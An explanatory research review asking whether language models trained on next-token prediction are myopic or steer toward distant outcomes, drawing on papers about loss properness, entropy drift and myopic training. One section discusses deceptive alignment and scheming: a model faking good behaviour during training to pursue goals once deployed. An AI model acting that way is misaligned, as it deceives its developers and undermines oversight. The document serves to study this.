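# Testing whether language models trained on next-token prediction steer toward distant outcomes

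## What it means for a next-token predictor to be short-sighted

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a short piece of text, often about a word long) that could come next. Developers train it to predict an enormous amount of existing writing, one token at a time. This training scores the model only on the next token, so it seems to give the model no reason to favour a token for its effect on what comes later. For this reason, people often call the model myopic, or short-sighted. Yet the same models produce rhymes, proofs and working programs, which look like the results of planning. Since at least 2020, AI safety researchers have discussed what "myopic" should mean for a machine-learning model, which versions of the claim are true, and how to test them experimentally. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish how a model learns from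 how it writes.

### Learning from given text, writing from its own

*Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (Newgas, 2026) explains training with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". Developers split it into pairs of an input and the token that follows, such as "The" with "cat", "The cat" with "sat", and "The cat sat" with "on". For each pair, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Training repeats this step tens of trillions of times.

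The quantity that the procedure pushes down is the prediction loss. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average of minus the log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "sat" a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; if it gave "sat" one chance in a hundred, the token adds 4.6. Certainty about the right token costs nothing.

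The most important part of the formula here is the context to the right of the bar, which always consists of the real preceding tokens. Suppose the text reads "The cat sat", but after "The cat" the model put 90% on "slept". Its loss is high because it gave "sat" little probability, but its next input is still "The cat sat". *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls this method by its standard name, teacher forcing, though "training on given text" is plainer. A base model is one that has been trained this way on a large corpus and has had no further tuning.

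Writing works differently from training. A user supplies some opening text, the prompt. The model gives probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one at random according to them (or takes the likeliest), appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. If it draws "slept", everything afterwards continues a text about a sleeping cat. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue for treating the two procedures separately. They calculate that with a 1% error rate at each token, the chance of at least one error in a 200-token answer is above 0.86. Errors can accumulate this way only during writing, because during training a wrong guess at one token doesn't change the next input.

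A model is trained on text that its outputs can't change, but when it generates text, its outputs determine all of it. Only during generation could the model gain anything by steering, which means giving a token more or less probability because of the later text or event it leads to. The question is whether a model trained only on text it was given would do this.

The description fits base models. Today's chatbots start out as base models, but as Newgas points out, their developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole responses and is adjusted according to a score for each one. An early token therefore affects the score through the text that follows it. Some large models also depart from pure next-token prediction before this stage. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) names DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 among those whose developers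 train them to predict several tokens ahead. This affects steering less than one might expect, because the additional targets also come from the given text and the model's choices still have no effect on them.

### The definition of 2022 and what it runs together

Murphy and Kinniment (2022), who ran an early experiment on steering, defined myopia for language models. In a myopic model, everything that goes into choosing the next token serves only to lower the loss on that token. A non-myopic model can accept a higher loss on the next token in exchange for a lower total loss over several tokens. For example, a model is non-myopic if it accepts 0.2 of extra loss on one token to save 0.05 on each of the next twenty, which lowers its total loss by 0.8. Murphy and Kinniment saw "no obvious incentives" for this in ordinary next-token training, but they expected it in models tuned on whole completions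 (the text a model writes after a prompt).

A model could make that trade in two ways. It has a limited amount of computation at each position in the text, and it could use some of it to work out things that will only help several tokens later. It would then predict the early part slightly worse and the later part better, without changing the text. Alternatively, it could shift probability toward a token whose continuation is easier to predict, which would change the text. The 2022 definition covers both, but only the shift in probability is steering.

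*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) pulls these apart by splitting the word into three senses.

- **Cognitive myopia** is the absence of looking ahead. A cognitively myopic model computes nothing about later tokens for any purpose. The post argues that training pushes base models away from this, since working out what comes later is often the best way to get the very next token right.
- **Prediction myopia** means that all of a model's computation at a position serves the prediction of the very next token. Here too the post argues that ordinary models are not myopic. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation at later positions can read intermediate results from earlier ones, and training adjusts the earlier computation to make those results useful (unless developers deliberately block this).
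- **Consequence-blindness** means that a model's output does not depend on what that output will bring about. The post holds that training on given text does aim at this. The text already exists, nothing the model outputs can alter it, and the right probability for a token is simply how likely it is to come next in text of that kind.

The last two are easy to confuse, and the post calls the mix-up one of the most common in discussions of the subject. A reader's comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives a toy model that keeps them separate. The data are triples $(x, z_1, z_2)$, and the task is to predict $z_1$ from $x$, and then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. A shared component $f$ turns $x$ into a summary; a component $g_1$ predicts $z_1$ from the summary; a component $g_2$ predicts $z_2$ from the summary together with the real $z_1$. Writing $\ell$ for the loss on a single prediction,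 training lowers

$$\ell\big(z_1,\, g_1(f(x))\big) + \ell\big(z_2,\, g_2(f(x), z_1)\big).$$

Both terms contain $f$. If $f$ is too small to support both predictions perfectly, training will give up some accuracy on $z_1$ where that gains more accuracy on $z_2$. So the model as a whole is not prediction-myopic. But the output of $g_1$ does not appear in the second term, because $g_2$ gets the real $z_1$. Suppose that $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1 = 0$, but depends on $x$ in some complicated way when $z_1 = 1$. Predicting $z_1 = 0$ more often than the data warrant would not make $z_2$ easier to predict, and it would worsen the loss on $z_1$. Training therefore pushes the model to prepare for later predictions, but not to bring about outcomes that are easy to predict.

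### A chess transcript

Chess records show the same separation. Suppose a model trained on records of amateur games reads one that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5. White threatens checkmate by taking the pawn on f7 with the queen. Players who see the threat mostly defend, for instance by moving a pawn to g6, while players who miss it may bring out the other knight with Nf6 and lose on the next move. To predict Black's reply well, the model therefore has to look ahead and work out the threat.

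A consequence-blind predictor then gives Nf6 the probability with which players of this apparent strength play it. It does not lower that probability because Black will lose, or raise it because the resulting checkmate would make the rest of the record very easy to predict. The predictor looks ahead to estimate what Black will do, but any stake it might have in the outcome does not affect the estimate.

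Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models of roughly this kind. They were small transformers that learned to predict the next character in 16 million game records from the website Lichess. Karvonen could read the contents of a square from the larger model's internal states with 99.6% accuracy. A similar method distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the same network with random parameters. The model apparently estimates the players' strength because that helps it predict their moves.

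Karvonen then computed a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to higher skill and added it while the model played against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish. In games that opened with twenty random moves, the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation Karvonen offers is that the random opening looks like poor play, so the unmodified model predicts more poor moves. If so, the model could have played better but didn't, because better moves were unlikely given the moves so far. This fits consequence-blindness about winning, but the experiment would not have detected a tendency to favor more predictable games.

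Karvonen also did not test directly for look-ahead. In chess, the clearer evidence for it comes from networks that are not language models. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an engine built to win. Cruz replaced the network's internal values for particular squares with values from a slightly altered position and measured how much probability the correct move lost. Squares that would matter several moves later affected the choice of the present move, apparently up to about the seventh move. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports something similar for an image model trained to draw only its own move. One can predict the opponent's reply and the follow-up better from the model's internal states than from a description of the board plus the true first move.

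How far ahead a language model computes seems to depend on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information the internal states before an answer share with those at later tokens. When the task required looking far ahead, the early states held information about tokens well past the next one. When local grammar was enough, the information was mostly about the nearest tokens. The paper uses "myopic" to mean lacking information about more distant tokens. A finding that language models "are not myopic" in this sense can be correct, but it isn't evidence about whether they steer toward distant outcomes.

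The content of a model's text also doesn't show whether the model is steering toward an outcome. A base model that continues a story about an ambitious minister will write schemes for gaining power, because that is what such a minister would do. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes this point about predicting power-seeking people in general. The actions in the text serve the character's goals, and the model predicting them can still be consequence-blind.

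### The next token, the completion and the next conversation

"Later" can also mean later steps or later episodes. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes per-step from per-episode myopia. In reinforcement learning, an episode is a stretch of activity that counts as one unit, such as a single game or debate. A per-step myopic model minimises its loss at the present step and never accepts a higher loss now to benefit later steps. A per-episode myopic model may make that trade within an episode, but not for the sake of other episodes.

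In Hubinger's own proposal, one model earns reward at each step for an argument that shifts a forecast of what a human will conclude. A per-step myopic model should present all its information at once, whereas a model that is not myopic in this way can earn more reward by releasing its information in small pieces and collecting a reward for each.

For a language model, the natural step is one token and the natural episode is one completion. Murphy and Kinniment define myopia at the token level, so a model is already non-myopic if it takes a loss now for the sake of a later token in the same completion. In a footnote, they mention a model that would make such sacrifices for *other* completions, but they leave it out of their experiments. Aidan O'Gara, commenting on a draft of their post, suggested that two pieces of generated text belong to the same episode if the model used one in generating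 the other. Under that rule, a long chat is a single episode, and a chat with somebody else the next day is a separate one.

Hubinger expects the per-step condition to be much easier to check than the per-episode condition, because an inspector would only have to detect whether a model is optimising over several steps at all, not how far the optimisation extends or whether it crosses the episode boundary. This is a plausible argument for starting with single tokens, but it assumes that an inspector can recognise multi-step optimisation inside a network. Looking ahead to get the next token right could easily be mistaken for it.

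### A myopic objective does not make a myopic model

The points so far about what training on given text favours concern the objective, the quantity that training pushes down, rather than the trained model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from reinforcement learning in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. During training, seeking the coin and running to the right would have earned the same score. Xu (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, likewise distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which the training may or may not produce.

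A model may compute something about distant effects even when developers deliberately choose a short-sighted objective. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA, a method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA trains a model on a human's judgement of whether each action is generally good, and leaves out the reward that the action leads to later. But the human may well think about distant effects when judging, and a model that predicts those judgements accurately would then have to compute something about those effects too.

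The argument that base models are consequence-blind also depends on the text being independent of the model. Hubinger notes that prediction is not inherently myopic, because a published forecast can change what it forecasts, and a predictor that took this into account could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. This cannot happen with training text that people wrote without the model's involvement. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* acknowledges that this assumption weakens as language models write more of the text in training corpora, and leaves open what follows in theory or in practice. This is a reason to test trained models directly, in settings where they generate text.

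AI safety researchers care about short-sightedness because of a worry called deceptive alignment: a model might behave as its developers wish during training in order to act differently once it is in use. Xu describes such deception as giving up reward now for reward later, and gives the example of a button that earns an agent 1 point in this episode but loses it 10 in the next. An agent concerned only with the present episode presses the button, while one that refrains makes the kind of sacrifice that faking good behaviour requires. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, likewise traces the motive for such faking to goals that reach beyond the training episode, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines schemers as models that seek some consequence of having influence once they are deployed. Murphy and Kinniment proposed looking for non-myopia because it is probably a precondition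 of deception and might be easier to detect, although not everyone agrees that their token-level version is close enough to the danger to be worth tracking. Behaviour that looks non-myopic would also not prove that an agent cares about later episodes, because, as Xu points out, an agent whose entire short-term goal was not to press the button would be perfectly myopic and behave just like the deceiver.

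## The rare word that leads to easy text

In a footnote to their post, Murphy and Kinniment describe a possible test for base models. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in a training corpus. Varied, ordinary English follows it 9,999 times, but once the text reads "this ~!@ a a a a a", with the "a" repeating for a long time. An experimenter prompts the trained model with "this" and looks at the next token. A myopic model should continue with an ordinary word. A model that writes "~!@" instead appears to be steering toward the long run of "a", which is very easy to predict.

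The strange token follows "this" in 0.01% of cases (the post mistakenly says 0.1%). Murphy and Kinniment concede that finding real examples would require searching an enormous training corpus. The case is still useful as a thought experiment because we can calculate exactly what a model would gain by steering.

### What the loss rewards

Write $q$ for the true share of cases in which the strange token follows "this", here 0.0001, and $p$ for the probability that the model gives it. Assume the model divides the remaining probability correctly among ordinary words, so that only $p$ can be wrong. Assume also that each of the 30 tokens after an ordinary word costs 3 nats, and that the model predicts each "a" in the run with certainty. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural; 3 nats correspond to a probability of about one in twenty.) Leaving out a constant for the choice among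 ordinary words, the average loss over the 31 tokens after "this" is

$$\big[-(1-q)\log(1-p) - q\log p\big] \;+\; \big[(1-q)\cdot 90 + q\cdot 0\big].$$

The left bracket is the loss on the token right after "this", and the right bracket is the loss on the 30 tokens after that. The right bracket doesn't contain $p$, because the corpus determines how often the run of "a" occurs and the model's predictions can't change that.

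So only the left bracket matters for choosing $p$. Its slope is $(1-q)/(1-p) - q/p$, which is zero exactly when $p = q$. The prediction loss is what statisticians call proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest average loss by giving the true probability. Raising $p$ to one half lowers the loss by about 8.5 nats the one time in 10,000 that the strange token comes, and raises it by 0.69 nats each of the other 9,999 times. The average loss rises by 0.69 nats per occurrence, and later loss does not fall.

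Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) use the same fact in a proof in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They give each position in a text its own adjustable number, which changes the model's predictions only at that position. The total loss is the sum of the losses on each token, and each number affects only one of them, so the value that minimizes that token's loss also minimizes the loss on the whole text.

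Now suppose the model writes the 30 later tokens itself, and training attributes their loss to the model's choice after "this". The run of "a" occurs as often as the model chooses it, and the right bracket becomes $90(1-p)$. Raising $p$ to one half still adds 0.69 nats of loss, but it also removes about 45. The best value of $p$ is now close to 0.989.

| Probability given to the strange token | Extra loss on that token | Loss on the next 30 tokens, given text | Loss on the next 30 tokens, model's own text |
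|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 90 | 45 |
| 0.989 | 4.5 | 90 | 1 |

Training on the model's own text doesn't create this incentive by itself. If developers train the model on text it wrote as though somebody else had written it, the strange token appears with frequency $p$, the probability the model already gives it. The loss is lowest at that probability, so on average training doesn't push $p$ up or down. Training rewards steering only if the loss on later tokens feeds back into the earlier choice.

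The toy model under *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, in which $g_1$ predicts $z_1$ and $g_2$ then predicts $z_2$, shows the same thing. Its inventor points out that even if $g_2$ received the predicted $z_1$ instead of the real one, training would not push $g_1$ to make the second prediction easier as long as its updates used only the loss on $z_1$. Training would push the shared component $f$ to do so if the updates traced the loss on $z_2$ back through the predicted $z_1$. Reinforcement learning on whole responses similarly lets later results affect how earlier predictions are trained.

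### Greedy prediction and look-ahead

A commenter on Murphy and Kinniment's post made the argument more general. Under a proper loss, the best prediction for the next token is its true probability given the text so far. The best prediction for the next several tokens, taken as a block, is the true probability of the block. These two predictions can't conflict, because for any two tokens

$$P(x_n, x_{n+1} \mid x_{<n}) = P(x_n \mid x_{<n})\, P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{<n}, x_n),$$

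and the first factor on the right is just the next-token prediction. A model that minimised its loss over all 31 tokens together would still give "~!@" a probability of 0.0001.

The commenter saw this as an objection to the 2022 definition of non-myopia, because with a proper loss and perfect learning, no model can lower its total loss by accepting a higher loss now. A model that isn't minimising a proper loss can depart from the true probabilities in many ways, and the commenter doubted that "non-myopic" would usefully describe them.

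The two approaches give the same probabilities but can lead to different output. Some generation software searches for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. The whole strange branch has a log probability of about −9.2, because everything after "~!@" is certain. A typical ordinary continuation of the same length is below −90, because each of its many words was one of many possible words. A search over whole continuations would therefore favour the strange token even if the model gave it the right probability.

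*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) explains the effect with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely single sequence of 20 flips is all heads, yet it comes up in about 0.08% of trials, while 13 to 15 heads come up in more than half. Anyone running the footnote's test would have to read the probability of "~!@" directly or draw a great many samples. Otherwise, they could attribute an effect of the search to the model.

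### Where the argument is weaker

The calculation assumes that the model can set $p$ freely. In a network with limited capacity, fitting other predictions could leave $p$ wrong, but no term in the loss would bias the error toward tokens with easy continuations.

Imperfect learning raises a more interesting problem. Cao and colleagues consider a model $\hat p$ that has learned human text imperfectly, and adjust it by the rule

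$$\tilde p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \hat p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\,1+\alpha_t}\; e^{-\alpha_t H(y_t)},$$

where $H(y_t)$ is the model's uncertainty about the whole remaining text if it writes the token $y_t$ now. When $\alpha_t$ is positive, tokens that lead to unpredictable text lose probability. Cao and colleagues prove that if one picks $\alpha_t$ to minimise the loss on human text, the adjusted model does at least as well on that text as the original. The proof assumes that one can train accurate predictors of $H$, and they call the procedure itself impractical.

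So a predictor can lower its loss on given text by taking into account how predictable the continuation will be. This is consistent with the proper-loss argument, because the adjustment helps only as far as it brings the probabilities closer to human usage. If a model tends to overrate tokens after which its predictions become uncertain, then high uncertainty after a token is evidence that people write that token less often than the model estimates. If the model instead overrated tokens that lead to easy text, the best $\alpha_t$ would be negative, which reverses the adjustment. The adjustment can't improve a model's probability for "~!@" if that probability is already correct.

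A base model might learn something like this correction during training. Researchers who examined its internal states would then find that it estimates how predictable the later text will be, and that these estimates affect the current token. This could look just like steering toward easy text. To distinguish the correction from steering, researchers would need to check whether the token's probability ends up at its frequency in human text or goes past it.

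Developers can also add such a rule outside the model. Ahmed and Singh built a generation method, EPIC, that reweights candidate tokens by the entropy (the average uncertainty) of the next several tokens. They report that language models acting as judges preferred its stories and summaries to those from widely used sampling methods. EPIC's choice of each token depends on the uncertainty of later tokens, but this dependence comes from the generation software, so it isn't evidence about what the model learned.

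Model-written training data weakens the argument in another way. Suppose an earlier model gave the strange token a probability of 1%, which is a hundred times too high, and its output makes up half of the next corpus. The token now follows "this" about 0.5% of the time in that corpus, and a new model that learns the corpus perfectly will reproduce that rate. Easy text has become more common, although no training step rewarded a model for spreading it. An incentive to spread it would require some further selection, for example if developers kept whichever model had made its own future training data easiest to predict.

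If a model treats the text it is continuing as its own, the true probability of the next token is whatever the model outputs, so the proper loss no longer singles out an answer. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* raises this problem and reports, from its author's experience, that larger models often detect that they are generating text, because generated text drifts away from the kind found in the corpus. Several commenters doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration in base models.

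Forecasts that people act on have the same structure. If a model forecasts a 50% chance that shops will run out of flour, a shortage might follow half the time, while a forecast of 99% might cause enough panic buying to produce a shortage 99% of the time. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the average loss would be 0.69 nats for the first and about 0.06 for the second, so a procedure that compared forecasts by the loss they lead to would favour the 99% forecast. Ordinary retraining on recorded outcomes makes no such comparison and could settle on either forecast.

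### How predictable is a model's own text?

If base models steered strongly toward easy text, they should predict their own writing better than human writing. Researchers have measured this, mostly for reasons unrelated to myopia. A model's average loss on text it sampled itself equals its entropy, so the test compares the model's entropy while it writes with its loss on human text.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, gave real passages to two LSTMs (an older kind of network) and two transformers, and let each model continue by ordinary random sampling. They collected more than 500 continuations and measured the uncertainty at each word, using the uncertainty at word 700 as the long-run value. They report this uncertainty as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss and amounts to the number of equally likely words the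 model is choosing among.

| Model and training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text | Rise in nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

All four models predicted human text better than their own. The GPT-2 comparison is a little less direct because OpenAI had not released that model's training data, so Braverman and colleagues used *New York Times* articles as the human text.

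They also show how a model can predict very well and still drift this far. Imagine a model that matches human text perfectly, except that at each word it has a one in a thousand chance of switching to random words for good. When the model predicts an existing text of 1,000 words, this flaw adds at most about one nat to its total loss, or a thousandth of a nat per word. When it writes 1,000 words itself, it has a 63% chance of ending in gibberish.

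Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a human-written story or a programming solution, along with the story prompt or coding problem if there was one. The model then continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. They averaged over 5,000 examples per setting and compared the model's entropy at each step with its loss on the human text at the same position. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising.

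For the two kinds of prose, larger models were hardly better at this. The gap between entropy and loss scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have a gap about 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would roughly halve the gap.

Their explanation involves rare tokens like "~!@". In a simplified model of the problem, a language model writes normally until it produces a token that it saw only once in training, and then becomes much more uncertain about what comes next. Human language contains so many rare items that more training data introduces new ones almost as fast as it makes the old ones familiar. If this is right, a token seen only once typically leads to text that is harder to predict, and the footnote's example, where such a token leads to easy text, is unusual.

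Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model by training it to follow requests, generally lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers suspect reflects a problem with its tokenizer settings.

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that text from the Mistral and Blablador services has lower entropy per word than a corpus of American English. But it estimated entropy from text samples, not the models' own probabilities, and it warns that one of its estimates is most likely wrong. Models offered through such services have also usually had further tuning, so the result is weak evidence about base models.

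### Why drift is not steering

An average perplexity can hide a mix of very low and very high scores. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses GPT-2 to score text from other generators and reports a perplexity of 25.4 for real web text. Highly repetitive text scores far below that, and text close to noise scores far above it. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) adds that researchers still have a poor understanding of whether longer outputs stay informative or become redundant.

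The samples that Cao and colleagues print from Qwen2.5-14B include both extremes. One continuation is a numbered list of tropical storms, at 0.55 nats per token. Another turns into a jumble of code fragments and broken words, at 7.6 nats per token. Someone looking for steering could easily take the list of storms as evidence, since the model has reached text that it predicts almost perfectly.

But a model can end up in repetitive text without favouring any token for the sake of what follows. After ten lines naming storms, an eleventh is the most likely continuation, because human-written pages with ten such lines usually have more. If a text has a 0.1% chance per token of falling into a repetitive pattern and, once in it, a 0.01% chance per token of getting out, about 61% of texts will be in the pattern after 1,000 tokens. The result would look much the same if the two probabilities were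 right for human text at the start of the pattern but slightly wrong later, when the context includes the model's own repetitions. Drift into gibberish is similar, because errors make further errors more likely.

The upward drift in entropy doesn't rule out steering, either. A model could have a weak preference for easy continuations while its accumulated errors raise entropy by much more than that preference lowers it. To detect the preference, one has to give the model real preceding text and let it choose only one word, before any errors have accumulated.

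Braverman and colleagues come close to doing this. One of their corrections compares the model's uncertainty about the next word after a word that a person wrote with its uncertainty after a word drawn from the model, given the same preceding human text. It then reweights the model's choices until the two averages match. A model that steered toward easy text would be less uncertain after its own words than after the human writer's, and the correction would have to raise that uncertainty. For the LSTM trained on Penn Treebank, the correction instead cut the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points, which implies that the uncorrected model had been choosing words that made the next word harder to predict. The result comes from one small network and looks only one word ahead, so it could miss a preference for text that becomes easy several words later, as the text after "~!@" does.

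## Training a model that cannot prepare for later tokens

Training on given text rewards a model for preparation, which means working something out at one token because it will help with later ones, but not for steering. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much language models gain from preparation. They trained transformers so that the loss on later tokens could not shape the computation at earlier ones, and compared these models' predictions with those of ordinary models.

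### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

Suppose a transformer processes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", with each word as one token. At every position, it computes internal states, which are long lists of numbers, in a series of layers. A step called attention lets it use the states from earlier positions, so when it predicts "Paris" after "in", it can use anything it computed at "Tower".

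Training changes the parameters according to the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The probability of "Paris" depends partly on the states at "Tower", so the loss on "Paris" has a gradient with respect to the computation at "Tower". If retrieving the tower's location at "Tower" makes "Paris" more likely, training strengthens that retrieval, even though the next token is "is".

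A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. To keep the effects apart, Wu and colleagues write $\theta_i$ for the parameters as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the expected loss at position $j$. In a text with $n$ positions, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j = i$ adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there. The terms with $j > i$ adjust it to improve later predictions, and myopic training drops them. In practice, a stop-gradient does this by giving later positions a copy of the earlier states that contains the same numbers but passes no gradient back. A later position still has access to the same information as in an ordinary model, but the earlier position gets no feedback about what would have been useful.

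Where the cut is placed matters when comparing experiments. Certain weights convert an earlier state into the "key" and "value" that attention reads. Wu and colleagues count these weights as part of the later position's computation, so the later loss still trains them. A myopic model can thus learn how to use earlier states, although training doesn't adjust those states for later use.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, this procedure ends at parameters $\tilde\theta$ that satisfy

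$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

This means that, given the states that earlier positions supply, no other parameters for the present position would predict the next token better on average. One of the theorem's conditions is that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee how it behaves in practice.

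### Two reasons why early states help later

Researchers often find information about later tokens in a model's early states. On path-finding tasks, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found it in models trained to predict one token at a time and in those trained to predict several. Such a finding doesn't show why the model computed the information. Wu and colleagues give two possible explanations.

In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that are useless there but help predict later tokens. Alternatively, the features most useful for predicting the next token may also happen to be useful later. Wu and colleagues call these features breadcrumbs, since the model leaves them behind without any training pressure to do so.

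It can be hard to tell preparation for later tokens from breadcrumbs. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites research showing that models recall facts about a noun as soon as it appears, and treats this as confirmation that they prepare for later tokens. For example, recalling the Eiffel Tower's location right after its name doesn't help predict the next token if that token is almost certainly "is". But in other texts the next words are "in Paris", and the preceding text doesn't always determine which will follow. The location may therefore be a breadcrumb, retrieved because it sometimes helps predict the next token.

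Myopic training can separate the pre-caching and breadcrumbs explanations because it removes the reward for pre-caching but leaves breadcrumbs in place. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance, the gap should be small.

The model could still be preparing a lot even if the gap is small. When a position stops preparing, its own prediction can improve while later predictions get worse, and the gap measures only the net effect. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate a second quantity, the local myopia bonus. They freeze an ordinary model and train another model of the same design that reads the frozen model's earlier states. The second model benefits from all the preparation in those states but doesn't have to do any itself. If it predicts much better than the ordinary model, the ordinary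 model was giving up a lot of accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones.

### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues invented a numerical task. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number $x_n$ from a standard normal distribution and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

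$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

The model only has to repeat the current number when the switch is off, but it has to add up the sines for the ten previous numbers when the switch is on. So computing $\sin(10x_n)$ never helps at position $n$ but may help at any of the next ten positions.

A two-layer transformer can easily sum the sines of the last ten numbers if it prepares. The first layer computes one sine at every position, and the second layer adds the last ten. Without preparation, the second layer has to compute the whole sum from the ten raw numbers at once, which is much harder for a small network.

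Wu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 30 million sequences for each of four values of $p$. They measured the error with the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less heavily than squared error does, and divided the loss by $p$. A model that always output zero would score 1.26.

| Model | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
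| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, while the myopic ones did little or no better than always predicting zero. This was true even at $p = 0.01$, where any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary models' internal states fit the two-step method. A linear formula could recover $\sin(10x_n)$ from the states after the first layer, but could recover the sines for earlier numbers only from the states after the second. The input $x_n$ has almost no correlation with $\sin(10x_n)$, so the formula couldn't have produced the sine from the raw input.

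Multiplication gave a less extreme result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the smallest GPT-2's architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, and counted an answer as right only if every digit was correct. When one number had four digits and the other eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of five or ten. The extra zeros are trivial to predict, so an ordinary model can use those positions to work on the product. Longer padding improved the ordinary model but reduced the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. The researchers suggest that the myopic model's training did not reward using the spare positions, and that the longer input also made the relevant digits harder to locate through attention.

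### How much ordinary text requires

The gap was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million text sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, each cut to 64 tokens. For comparison, they also trained a version that predicted each next token from only the current one.

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
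|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| Locally myopic (reads the ordinary model's earlier states) | 3.26 | 26.0 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model keeps about 94% of that benefit without pre-caching. The local myopia bonus is 0.02 nats, so the small gap doesn't seem to come from a large harm and a large benefit canceling out. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in models of this size. But the table gives a single figure for each model, and a difference as small as 0.02 nats could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

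On text from books, the myopic model had a lower loss than the ordinary model near the start of a sequence, where it could use all its computation for the next token and had little past to draw on. It soon fell behind, and its loss over the whole sample was 4.77, compared with 4.67 for the ordinary model.

This is close to the tradeoff in Murphy and Kinniment's definition, under which a non-myopic model incurs a higher loss now for a lower total loss. Ordinary GPT-2 appears to make this tradeoff on a small scale, through its internal computation. The sequences were also short, so preparation at the first token could help at most 63 tokens later. In a long proof or program, it might help thousands of tokens later, so these runs may understate the value of preparation.

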